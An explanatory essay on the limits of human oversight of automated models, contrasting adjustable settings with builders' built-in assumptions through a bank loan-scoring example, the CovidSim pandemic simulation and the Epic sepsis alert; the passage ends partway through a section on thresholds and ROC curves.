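# What users can and cannot change in automated models, and how this limits oversight

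## Settings, built-in assumptions and what oversight requires

An automated model is a computer program that turns data about a case into a score, a forecast or a recommendation. Banks use such models to decide on loans, hospitals to identify patients who may be getting worse, and governments to compare policies in an epidemic. Three parties are usually involved. The builder designs and trains the model, the deployer (a bank, a hospital, a court) puts it to use, and the user works with its output day to day. Deployers and users can normally change a few inputs, called settings, without rebuilding the model. The builder decided the rest beforehand, including which event the model predicts, which records it learned from and what form its equations take. These choices are the model's built-in assumptions, and no setting can change them.

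The division matters because organisations often hold the deployer's staff responsible for what a model does. These staff can correct a fault only if they notice it and can change something that affects it. How often both conditions hold varies considerably between systems. The terms are easiest to define with a small invented example.

### A bank and its loan model

Suppose a bank buys a loan-scoring model from a software company. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning the applicant is more likely to repay. The bank can change only one setting, the threshold, which is the lowest score at which the system approves a loan. If the bank raises the threshold from 60 to 70, fewer people get loans and, if the scores predict repayment, a larger share of borrowers repay. Real deployers often have a similar control. Hospitals, for example, choose the score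 at which a sepsis alert goes off.

The company settled everything else before the bank signed the contract, including the outcome definition, which is the recorded event that the model predicts. It chose "ninety days behind on payments within two years". This definition counts a borrower who falls four months behind and then repays in full as a failure, and one who stops paying in the third year as a success. The bank may care more about money lost, or about customers whom a loan pushes into hardship, but the score measures neither directly.

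The company also chose the training data, which are other lenders' records of past loans. Those records show repayment only for people whom the lenders accepted, so they contain nothing on how the people they turned away would have done. It chose the features, the facts about an applicant that count towards the score, and left out rent payments. It chose the form of the model, a weighted sum, in which a short stay at the current address costs every applicant the same number of points, student and pensioner alike. Training then fixed the learned weights, the number of points that each feature carries. (Much technical writing calls these numbers parameters.)

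When an applicant leaves the income box empty, the program fills in a low figure, on the assumption that the applicant has little income. But self-employed applicants often leave it empty because the form asks for a monthly salary and they do not draw one.

None of this is a malfunction, and the program would pass a test against its specification. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that problems with automated decisions often start outside the model itself, in the purpose it serves and in mistaken assumptions about its design and use. They treat automated decision-making as a process that runs from the commissioning of a system to the effects of its decisions. On that view, the bank did have one large choice, whether to buy this model, and made it before any of its staff had seen a score.

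### Five kinds of control

People speak loosely of having control over a model, and the word covers at least five different things.

| Kind of control | At the bank | What it leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Entering case data | A loan officer types in an applicant's income | The rule that turns income into points |
| Changing a setting | The head of lending moves the threshold | Every score, and the order of the applicants |
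| Override | An officer approves one applicant whom the system refused | The model, and so the next applicant with the same data |
| Local retraining | The bank's analysts refit the learned weights to the bank's own loans | The outcome definition, the features, the weighted sum |
| Redesign | The company changes the outcome definition or the handling of empty boxes | Nothing, in principle |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar range of interventions, from correcting one output to halting a process, passing a case upwards, and retraining or redesigning the system. It also sorts oversight into layers by who acts and when. Real-time oversight stops or replaces single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight uses accumulated results to recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when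 a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. In the paper's radiology example, the radiologist corrects one patient's report, and the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. Neither alters the model. People in one layer can often only report a recurring fault to another layer, and in the loan case the layer that could fix it is in a different company.

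The order of the table does not exactly match the strength of each form of control. Entering case data can give more control than it seems to. An officer who knew about the empty income box could divide a self-employed applicant's yearly profit by twelve, enter the result and remove the fault for that applicant. Applicants themselves sometimes have no such control. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) examines consumer-finance models and describes people who receive a fixed prediction, one that no action available to them would change.

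An override can produce any decision in a single case, but it has to be repeated for each new case. If the system refuses three hundred people a day and thirty of them left the income box empty, somebody has to find those thirty every day.

### Why counting settings misleads

Suppose the company now offers a second version of its product with twenty sliders in place of one threshold. Whether the bank gains any control depends on what the sliders do. Researchers who study artificial agents use a measure called empowerment for how much an agent can influence its surroundings through its actions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives an example that applies directly to the sliders. If an agent has 100 actions that all have the same effect, its empowerment is zero. If one of those actions has a different effect, its empowerment is the logarithm of 2, the same as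 if it had only two actions with different effects.

The opposite error is also possible. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) gives the example of the sine curves sin(αx), a family with a single adjustable number, α. For any number of points, there is an arrangement that these curves can divide into two classes in every possible way, given the right α for each division. A loan model built this way, with one dial, could in theory produce any set of approvals. Nobody could use it sensibly, though, because a slight turn of the dial would change the approvals in ways no one at the bank could foresee.

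A better measure looks at reachable results, which are all the results that some combination of the available settings can produce. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, applied the idea to systems that recommend films. A user can reach a film, in their sense, if some permitted change to the user's ratings would lead the system to recommend it. They trained models of different sizes on about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films and checked which films were within reach of anyone. In the smallest model the figure was about 60 per cent for users who had seen fewer than 100 films; in the largest it was about 99 per cent. (Their check can miss some reachable films, so the true shares may be higher.)

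However, the larger models gave more control only to users who could influence more ratings. When users could only react to five newly suggested films, they could reach more with the smaller models. Reach therefore depends on both the model and its controls. *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (2021) points out that the most a user could achieve depends on design choices such as the interface, so an analyst can calculate it without predicting how users will behave.

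### What a threshold can reach

Suppose the loan model gives ten applicants ten different scores. The bank approves or refuses each one, so there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible sets of approvals, from nobody to everybody. With one threshold, the system approves applicants from the top of the ranking down to some point and refuses the rest. It can approve nobody, the top one, the top two and so on up to all ten, which makes 11 sets. The bank cannot get any of the other 1,013 sets by moving the threshold.

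If the bank uses separate thresholds for two groups of five, such as new and existing customers, each threshold allows six results within its group, from no approvals to five. The bank can combine these results freely, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 possible sets of approvals. Dividing the customers into more groups gives more sets.

| Control | Reachable sets of approvals | Share of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
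| One threshold for all ten | 11 | 1.1% |
| Two groups of five, a threshold for each | 36 | 3.5% |
| Five groups of two, a threshold for each | 243 | 23.7% |
| Ten groups of one, a threshold for each | 1,024 | 100% |

With ten groups of one, the bank is deciding each case separately, and the thresholds are overrides under another name.

Short of that point, the bank cannot approve a lower-ranked applicant and refuse a higher-ranked one in the same group, because any threshold low enough to approve the first also approves the second. This limits the bank most when the number of loans is fixed. If it has money for exactly four, there are 210 ways to choose four applicants out of ten, but a single threshold can produce only one of these selections and a pair of thresholds only five. The bank can still set the number of loans, but who gets them depends very largely on the company's ranking.

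This kind of counting has a formal basis in empowerment, which is the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry into the result. When the same action always leads to the same result, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of different results, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) states and *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves. This is because the action fully determines the result, so the information is greatest when the agent picks each reachable result equally often. For the bank, empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 11, or about 3.5 bits, out of a possible 10. With two thresholds, it is about 5.2 bits.

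The count is limited because it gives every set of approvals equal weight. No bank would want most of the 1,013 unreachable sets, such as the five worst applicants and nobody else. The bank needs to know whether it can reach the right set, and an empty income box can put that set out of reach. Suppose the five salaried applicants rank first to fifth and the five self-employed applicants rank sixth to tenth. The applicant in sixth place left her income blank, and with her true income she would rank third. The bank has money for four loans, so it should lend to her and to the top three. A single threshold low enough to approve her also approves the applicants in fourth and fifth place. If the bank has separate thresholds for salaried and self-employed applicants, it can approve the top three salaried applicants and only her from the self-employed group.

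If she were in eighth place, behind two self-employed applicants who did fill in the box, changing the threshold would not fix the problem, because any threshold that approved her would also approve both of them. A setting can make up for a faulty built-in assumption only when it happens to separate the people affected by the fault from those who are not.

### Choices that pass for technical detail

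Outsiders can see some of a builder's choices more easily than others. In *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022, revised May 2025), Judson and Feigenbaum argue that public debate about computing focuses on how scientists frame a problem and overlooks three classes of more obscure technical choices that may matter just as much to its social effects.

A heuristic model is a simplified setting in which researchers can prove something they cannot prove about the real system. Cryptographers, for example, prove many schemes secure in the "random-oracle model", although some schemes with such proofs are known to be insecure in contrived cases. An assumption, in Judson and Feigenbaum's sense, is a specific statement that people rely on without proof and that is true or false regardless of the application. Examples are that a certain mathematical problem is hard, or that an aircraft's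 sensor measures correctly. A parameter is a number that selects one algorithm from a family with the same basic design.

Their leading example of a parameter comes from the 2020 United States census. The Census Bureau protected people's privacy by adding calibrated noise to its statistics. A number called epsilon sets the trade-off between accuracy and privacy, and the Bureau chose 19.61. The method guarantees that including one person's data cannot change that person's expected gain or loss by more than a certain factor, which at 19.61 is over three hundred million. That is only an upper limit on the harm, but it is a very weak formal guarantee. Most people can understand trading accuracy for privacy, but very few can judge whether 19.61 is a reasonable setting.

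The bank's threshold is a parameter in this sense. Judson and Feigenbaum give a similar example, the cut-off in a résumé-screening program, which determines exactly which candidates a person will look at. But their three classes do not match the division between settings and built-in assumptions. Some parameters stay with the builder, such as the learning rate, which governs how strongly each error during training changes the model. The builder decides which numbers become settings by choosing what to put in the interface. The company's outcome definition and training data belong to none of the three classes. Judson and Feigenbaum call such choices modelling assumptions and set them aside, arguing that they already get far more scrutiny. "Built-in assumption" is the wider term and covers both these choices and the parameters that stay with the builder.

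Two of the six hazards they attach to such choices bear directly on settings. The first is that mathematical notation can make a social decision look like a technical fact. The second is that for many parameters no technical test could show that a chosen value was wrong, because the value expresses a preference between two goods. They add that computer scientists often use such parameters to shift responsibility for a contested decision onto whoever has to pick the number. They support this with examples and do not measure how common it is, but it fits the loan model rather well. By leaving the threshold open, the company leaves the bank to decide how many creditworthy people to turn away in order to avoid one bad loan, while the company still decides what counts as a bad loan.

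### Causal power and epistemic access

Whether a person in the bank counts as overseeing the model depends on what oversight is for. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that its main purpose is to reduce risk, and that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. The first is causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and which action would reduce it. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a very dull job can prevent. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly. On their account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. Later design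 research, such as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), has adopted the same four conditions, and EU law requires effective oversight of high-risk systems.

The definition doesn't specify how much power and knowledge is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues acknowledge this and defend it on the grounds that a factory robot and an admissions program have different requirements. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. Self-control and good intentions depend mostly on the person and the job. Causal power depends heavily on what the builder left open to change, and epistemic access on what the builder disclosed. An overseer can easily have one without the other.

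Suppose a loan officer may overrule any refusal, and her screen shows a name, a score of 52 and the word "refuse". She has complete causal power over this applicant's loan. But the company treats the way its model handles empty boxes as a trade secret, an example of what Cobbe and colleagues list as intentional opacity, so she cannot tell this unsound refusal from the forty sound ones she saw that morning. She cannot learn to do so from experience either, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Gaube and colleagues divide successful monitoring into having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. The loan officer lacks the right information, so more diligence or training in reading scores would not help.

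By contrast, an analyst in the bank's risk department knows about the fault but can't correct it herself. She has compared several thousand forms with their scores and worked out that an empty income box lowers a self-employed applicant's score by about 15 points. She may change only the approval threshold, which is 60. Lowering it to 45 would approve the applicants who should have scored 60 or more, but also everyone else who scored between 45 and 59. She could instead stop all lending by raising the threshold above 100. Sterz and colleagues would count that as a real option, though an unattractive one, unlike a "pseudo-option", which only seems to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. She could also write to the company, which would give her some causal power over the fault if the company reads such letters and acts on them, but would be a pseudo-option if it files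 them unread.

Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer of a program that rates university applicants might need only the power to overwrite or disregard its outputs and to report problems to the provider. The officer at the bank has these powers, yet self-employed applicants are still refused. The power to overrule outputs is enough only if the overseer can recognise which ones need overruling.

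The two conditions may also be linked in how overseers see their own position. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These self-reports don't show how much the participants actually knew.

The bank could repair part of the damage without the company's help. The officer and the analyst together have what this requires, and a memo from one to the other would be enough to establish that when a self-employed applicant leaves the income box empty, a monthly figure should be worked out and entered. Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight is often spread over several people in this way and depends on information passing between them. The outcome definition is harder to address. An officer can see an empty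 box in an applicant's file, but the file doesn't show what the score would have been had the company defined failure as money lost instead of ninety days' delay. Finding that out would require training the model again on a different outcome, which only the company can do.

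## A pandemic simulation with 940 inputs

The bank in the loan example could change only one number, while a person who runs CovidSim can change all 940 of its inputs. CovidSim simulates the spread of COVID-19 through a whole country. A team at Imperial College London developed it, and its results informed the British government's decision to order a lockdown in March 2020. Changing the inputs still cannot correct every fault the program might have.

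### What the program simulates

CovidSim is an individual-based simulation, which represents each person separately instead of working with totals of healthy and infected people. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team adapted it from an earlier model for planning against pandemic influenza. The program first creates an artificial population by distributing people across the country according to population density, giving them ages and households that match the census, and assigning them to schools and workplaces of realistic size within realistic commuting distance. Infection can then pass between people at home, at school, at work or through random meetings in the community. With the values the team chose, about a third of transmission happened in households, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the wider community.

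Other inputs describe the illness. The team assumed an incubation period of 5.1 days and made people with symptoms 50 per cent more infectious than people without them. They assumed that 4.4 per cent of infected people would go to hospital, that 30 per cent of those would need critical care, and that half the patients in critical care would die. Overall, 0.9 per cent of infections were fatal. Some of these figures came from early Chinese data and some from the opinion of clinicians.

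The program represents public health measures as changes in how often people meet. General social distancing, for example, cuts contacts outside home, school and work by 75 per cent and contacts at work by 25 per cent, but raises contacts at home by 25 per cent. The team assumed that half of households would comply with household quarantine.

### How Report 9 used it

Ferguson and colleagues published their results on 16 March 2020. They compared mitigation, which slows an epidemic, with suppression, which makes case numbers fall. The predictions depended heavily on the reproduction number, R<sub>0</sub>, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. With R<sub>0</sub> at 2.4 and no measures, the program predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain. The best mitigation policy halved that figure but still needed eight times as many critical-care beds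 as the country could provide, so the team concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Simulation model reveals new information on the spread of Covid-19*, the government's scientific advisory committee, SAGE, used the report to start the lockdown.

Suppression might have to last until a vaccine arrived, so the team also modelled relaxing it from time to time. Schools and universities close, and general social distancing begins, when the weekly number of new intensive-care cases rises above an "on" trigger. Both measures stop when the number falls below an "off" trigger. Sick people isolate and their households quarantine throughout. The table gives the predicted deaths over two years under all four measures, with the "off" trigger set at a quarter of the "on" trigger.

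| R<sub>0</sub> | "On" trigger: 60 cases | 200 cases | 400 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 5,600 | 14,000 | 26,000 |
| 2.2 | 6,900 | 17,000 | 31,000 |
| 2.4 | 8,700 | 24,000 | 39,000 |
| 2.6 | 12,000 | 30,000 | 48,000 |

Changing only these two inputs thus gives predicted deaths ranging from 5,600 to 48,000. A government can choose the trigger, but it has to estimate R<sub>0</sub>. Acting at 60 cases a week instead of 400 cuts predicted deaths by a factor of four or more in every row, while going from the lowest estimate of R<sub>0</sub> to the highest roughly doubles them. Over these ranges, then, the trigger affected predicted deaths more than R<sub>0</sub> did. The lower trigger also added fairly little time under social distancing in the simulation. At an R<sub>0</sub> of 2.4, distancing was in force for 78 per cent of the time with a trigger of 60, compared with 71 per cent with a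 trigger of 400.

### Parameters, structure and scenario

Most of CovidSim's inputs are in two files, and the user types a few more, including R<sub>0</sub> and the two triggers, on the command line when starting a run. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, counted 940 inputs. They counted every entry in a list separately, so a list of contact rates for 17 age groups adds 17 to the total. Many other inputs, such as those for vaccination, were not used in the COVID-19 simulations. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much control a user has.

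Edeling and colleagues write a prediction as

q = q(ξ, M, S)

where q is the quantity of interest, such as total deaths. The Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for the parameters, the internal inputs such as the number of days before an infected person becomes infectious. M is the model structure, meaning the places, processes and equations that the programmers wrote into the code. S is the scenario to which someone applies the model, including the choice of measures, R<sub>0</sub>, the triggers and the state of the epidemic at the start.

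The parameters ξ, the scenario S and the model M can each be wrong, which gives parameter, scenario and structural uncertainty. The distinction between ξ and S is partly a convention. Edeling and colleagues note that they could have treated the scenario values as further parameters, but they kept them separate because Ferguson and colleagues had presented their results that way. M is more clearly distinct, because a user can change ξ and S by typing a different number but has to write new code to change M. CovidSim's code is now public, so a capable programmer can do this, but it means redesigning the model and takes far more work than changing a setting.

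### What a Sobol index measures

A sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs to measure how much each contributes to variation in the output. Edeling and colleagues used Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of the output, a standard measure of how widely it spreads around its average. To find the first-order index of one input, an analyst holds that input at some value and averages the output over all the values that the other inputs might take. The analyst then repeats this for other values of the chosen input and sees how much the average moves. As a formula, with the notation of Gugole, Coffeng and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies*, adapted to CovidSim:

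S<sub>i</sub> = Var(E[q | ξ<sub>i</sub>]) / Var(q)

Here E[q | ξ<sub>i</sub>] is the average output for a given value of input i, and Var is the variance. (The index S<sub>i</sub> is unrelated to the scenario S.) An index of 0.5 means that the input alone accounts for half the variance in the output. If the inputs vary independently, the first-order indices add up to at most 1, and any shortfall comes from interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

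Suppose a toy model predicts 100 deaths for each day that patients wait before isolating, plus 100 for each day that their households wait before going into quarantine. The first delay could be anything from 2 to 6 days and the second anything from 3 to 5, with all values equally likely. Average deaths rise from 600 to 1,000 as the first delay goes from 2 to 6 days, and from 700 to 900 as the second goes from 3 to 5. The first delay changes average deaths by twice as much over its range, and because variance depends on the square of the spread, its index is 0.8 and the other's is 0.2.

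If the analyst now decides that the second delay could also be anything from 2 to 6 days, both indices become 0.5. The model is the same, and each day of delay still causes 100 deaths, but the indices have changed because the analyst's opinion about the plausible range has changed.

### From 940 inputs to 19

Edeling and colleagues studied the policy that combined all four measures because it was closest to what the United Kingdom did. They could not vary 940 inputs at once. Testing every combination of just two values for each of 19 inputs would take 2<sup>19</sup> = 524,288 runs, and each extra input doubles that number.

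The researchers first set aside inputs that seemed irrelevant, partly on the advice of the Imperial team. Sixty inputs went into at least one of their analyses. In three exploratory rounds, they used a sampling method that starts with one value for each input and adds more only where this seems worthwhile. At each step, the method compares CovidSim's output for some new sets of values with the predictions of a simple approximation fitted to the earlier runs. It then adds values for the input, or combination of inputs, where the approximation was furthest off. Nineteen inputs received extra values at least once, and these went into the final analysis.

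Each of the 19 inputs had a range based on data or expert opinion, with every value in the range equally likely. The researchers ran CovidSim 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. The first had a low trigger and so imposed strict control. The second was the combination in *Report 9* with the highest predicted deaths.

| | Strict scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| R<sub>0</sub> | 2.4 | 2.6 |
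| "On" and "off" triggers, weekly intensive-care cases | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
| Variance from the three most influential inputs | about 50% | about 67% |
| Variance from all 19 inputs, each on its own | just under 80% | about 90% |
| Relative spread of the inputs, on average | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Relative spread of predicted deaths, on average | 0.610 | 0.387 |
| Output spread divided by input spread | 3.13 | 1.99 |

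The same three inputs mattered most in both scenarios: the rate of contact in the community under social distancing, compared with normal life; the delay before sick people isolate; and the latent period between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The latent period mattered mainly in the first weeks. A government has some influence over the first two, through its rules and faster testing, but it cannot change the latent period. Gugole and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate model of the Dutch epidemic, where the results depended most on how many people followed the measures and how well the authorities could trace infections.

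The last row of the table measures amplification by comparing relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Predicted deaths varied about three times as much as the average input in the strict scenario and about twice as much in the looser one. For the strict scenario, *Report 9* gave a single figure of 8,700 deaths. The average over the 3,000 runs was almost double that, and a few combinations of inputs gave five or six times as many. In the looser scenario, a run with the default inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, while runs with other plausible inputs reached that total in under 200.

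### How far the percentages can be trusted

These percentages depend on the ranges, as they did in the toy model. The delay before isolation has a default of 1 day and a range of 0.5 to 3.5 days, so the analysis allowed it to more than triple. Social contact has a default of 0.25 and a range of only 0.15 to 0.35. In an article for *ERCIM News*, Edeling and Crommelin describe the inputs as varying within 20 per cent of their baseline values, but the study's table gives much wider ranges for several of them, including the delay. Varying the delay by only 20 per cent, from 0.8 to 1.2 days, would almost certainly have made it look far less important.

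The ranges also affect the average prediction. The range for the isolation delay has a midpoint of 2 days, twice the default. Slower isolation lets the virus spread further, which probably explains part of the gap between the average run and the figure in *Report 9*.

The 19 inputs do not include the chance of dying once infected. Ferguson and colleagues gave a range of 0.4 to 1.4 per cent for it, but the final analysis kept it fixed and so could not attribute any of the variance to it. The shares of variance also apply only to the two scenarios, and they differed between them.

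The amplification figure divides the spread of the output by the average spread of a single input, so it tends to rise when many inputs each have a substantial effect on the result. A program that only multiplied 19 independent inputs of this spread together would score about 5. A score of 3 therefore does not mean that a 10 per cent error in one input becomes a 30 per cent error in deaths. The main point Edeling and colleagues draw from the score still holds, which is that a single prediction without a range gives a false impression of precision.

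### Why the observed deaths fell outside most of the range

Edeling and colleagues compared their predictions with recorded deaths in the United Kingdom. In the strict scenario, recorded deaths were well above most of the predicted range. The looser scenario came closer but still did not fit well. Varying the 19 inputs across their whole ranges did not close the gap.

Part of the explanation is the scenario, in which the simulated epidemic grew too slowly at first. Edeling and colleagues concluded that the real epidemic must have started earlier than the Imperial team had assumed. They cite the same finding from *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020), which used independent runs of CovidSim with about 70 million simulated people. Rice and colleagues adjusted R<sub>0</sub> and the starting conditions, which Edeling and colleagues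 consider a better way to remove the error than adjusting the triggers.

They had tried adjusting the triggers. From hospital data, they estimated that the real measures began at 238 new intensive-care cases a week and ended at 46, but using these values did not improve the predictions in any important respect. The calculation looks doubtful, however. They got 238 by multiplying a seven-day rolling average of new hospital admissions, 1,987, by the 12 per cent of patients who went to intensive care. Such an average normally gives admissions per day, which would make the weekly number of intensive-care cases about 1,670. The test may therefore have used triggers that were about a seventh of the correct values.

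The "off" trigger posed another problem because CovidSim reopens schools and ends social distancing at the same moment, which never happened in the United Kingdom. Edeling and colleagues used the end of the stay-at-home order on 13 May as a substitute. The user can choose the number at which the rule acts, but the rule itself, which ties the two measures together, is built into the simulation.

Edeling and colleagues suggest that the model's structure may be another reason why the early predictions were too low. CovidSim has households, schools, universities and workplaces, but it doesn't explicitly represent the spread of the virus inside care homes and hospitals. The researchers note that this spread made up a significant part of the British epidemic, but they did not measure how much of the shortfall its omission explains.

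Users cannot add a care home by changing any combination of the 940 inputs. They could raise R<sub>0</sub> until the total number of deaths looked right, but the extra infections would occur among schoolchildren, office workers and their families rather than in care homes. The program would fit the recorded deaths but could still mislead anyone using it to decide whether to close schools or test care-home staff.

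A government sees the number of deaths every day and can notice within weeks that a prediction is too low, whereas the bank never learns what happens to the applicants it refuses. However, the death total does not show why the prediction is too low. The cause could be a late start date, an underestimate of R<sub>0</sub> or a missing care-home sector. To tell these apart, someone has to look at where people are dying and know that the program does not include care homes.

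### Whether Report 9 was a forecast

It may be unfair to judge *Report 9* by its death totals at all. Edeling and colleagues themselves stress that Ferguson and colleagues did not claim their inputs would match the deaths of the coming months. The report's main message was that a country would need several measures at once, and that doing nothing would be disastrous. Both conclusions hold across the whole range of R<sub>0</sub> tested in the report. Doing nothing led to between 410,000 and 550,000 deaths, and all four measures together led to 48,000 at most. *Report 9* also found that the relative merits of the mitigation policies hardly depended on R<sub>0</sub>, on the trigger or on how deadly the virus was. The University of Edinburgh, where Rice and colleagues did their re-analysis, says it confirmed that the original predictions were accurate.

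This is a good defence of the choice between lockdown and doing nothing, where the difference was enormous, but it is weaker for closer choices. A comparison between two policies can still be right if an error affects both equally, but leaving out care homes may not affect both equally. For example, asking people over 70 to keep their distance may do little for care-home residents who catch the virus from staff. The program's builders also presented it as more than a way of ranking policies. The project page, the MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis' *CovidSim*, describes it as informing health policy through "quantitative forecasts" of cases, deaths and hospital admissions.

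Edeling and Crommelin want modellers to publish error bars, and point to the ensembles used in weather and climate research, which combine many simulations. They say their findings are not an argument against modelling. Error bars that come only from varying one model's inputs would still leave out structural uncertainty. Gugole and colleagues explain that researchers can reveal this kind of uncertainty only by comparing the model with independent observations or with other models.

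### Comparing models with different structures

School closures offer a small comparison of this kind. According to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, Rice and colleagues found with CovidSim that closing schools and keeping younger people apart would reduce peak demand for intensive care but lead to more deaths in later waves. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* (2025) used a different model, with data from 74 countries for 2020 to 2022, to simulate what would have happened if schools had stayed open. Its median estimates are that closures increased COVID-19 deaths by 7 per cent in the United Kingdom and reduced them by 73 per cent in Thailand.

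The two models agree on the direction of the effect in Britain, which is better evidence than thousands more runs of either one, though it doesn't rule out an omission that they share. *Report 9* already contained a sign of the effect. With an R<sub>0</sub> of 2.4, the best mitigation policy cut deaths by about half, but the same policy with school closures added cut them by only about 30 per cent. The effect depends heavily on the scenario, and under suppression it was reversed. At the lowest trigger, adding school closures to the other three measures cut deaths from 85,000 to 8,700.

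Some public bodies now routinely collect projections from several models. The documentation of flepiMoP, a modelling program from early 2020, lists American hubs it contributes to for COVID-19, influenza and RSV, another respiratory virus. When different teams model the same scenario, their answers can differ because of the models' structure as well as their inputs. Someone who reads the results of only one model would not see these differences.

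Builders can also turn a structural choice into a setting. The software group behind CovidSim has a separate model that includes care homes, and mrc-ide's *carehomes parameters* lists inputs for contact among residents and between staff and residents. Baister (2024) modelled residents, staff and the general public as separate groups in one Scottish health board, and tested how much the results depended on visits, shift patterns and staff who work in more than one home. A sensitivity analysis of CovidSim could not have shown that any of these factors mattered, because the program has no inputs for them.

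Other programs let the user choose between whole structures. IDM's *Parameters* lists four ways of building the population in Covasim, a model of the same general type as CovidSim, from random contacts to a more realistic network. *Covid19EERAModel*, a Scottish program, requires the user to select one of three model structures before it will run. Users therefore have some control over M, but they can choose only among the versions the builders have written, and anyone who needs a different one has to program it.

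## A hospital sepsis alert whose threshold each hospital sets

Hospitals that use the Epic Sepsis Model can change far fewer numbers than a CovidSim user, but they can refit its current version to their own patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. Epic Systems, an American company, includes the model in its electronic health records software to warn staff about patients at risk.

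Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and the second in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports Epic's own figures for August 2025, when 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### From patient record to alert

Version 2 gives every patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. It uses 66 features, including age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medicines, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026). The model is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, which combines many small decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the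 heart rate is above a certain value. Training adds the trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. When a patient's score reaches the hospital's threshold, an alert prompts a clinician to consider treatment. The score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60 per cent chance of sepsis.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, prepared version 2. Epic had already fixed the model's architecture, inputs and hyperparameters (numbers that govern training, such as how many trees to build). The group's staff matched each input to the corresponding entry in their records, then trained the model on about 250,000 encounters (visits or stays) from the first five months of 2023.

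| Part of version 2 | What Epic decides | What the hospital decides |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Which 66 features count | Which entry in its records supplies each one |
| Form of the model | Boosted trees and their hyperparameters | Nothing |
| Outcome definition | Sepsis-3 | Nothing |
| Learned weights | A ready-trained "global" version | Whether to refit them to its own patients |
| Threshold | A suggested 25 for the first evaluation | The number in use |
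| Alerts | How they appear in the software | Who sees them, and how long to mute repeats |

Sepsis-3 is an international consensus definition of sepsis from 2016. In the version Wong, Currey and colleagues used, a patient has sepsis if signs of organ failure appear around the time of a suspected infection. Organ failure means a rise of at least two points on a standard scale called SOFA. An infection counts as suspected if clinicians ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, starting close to when they ordered the culture.

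This outcome definition therefore depends on what clinicians do. If nobody suspects an infection and the patient gets no culture or antibiotics, the patient counts as not having sepsis. Local retraining cannot correct this, because the hospital's own records have the same gap.

### Version 1 and the Michigan study

Version 1 was a penalised logistic regression. It used a weighted sum, much like the bank's loan model, and a penalty during training kept the weights small. Epic trained it on 405,000 encounters from three health systems and gave every hospital the same weights.

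*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. With a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18 per cent), but only 843 of those patients had sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. Its AUROC, a measure of how well the scores rank patients, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

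Epic replied that the researchers had chosen the threshold badly, although their threshold of 6 was within the range that Epic recommended. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alerts. Each health system, it said, had to find its own balance. Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

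### What a threshold can do to an ROC curve

Two rates describe how a threshold performs. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients with sepsis who get an alert. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without sepsis who get one.

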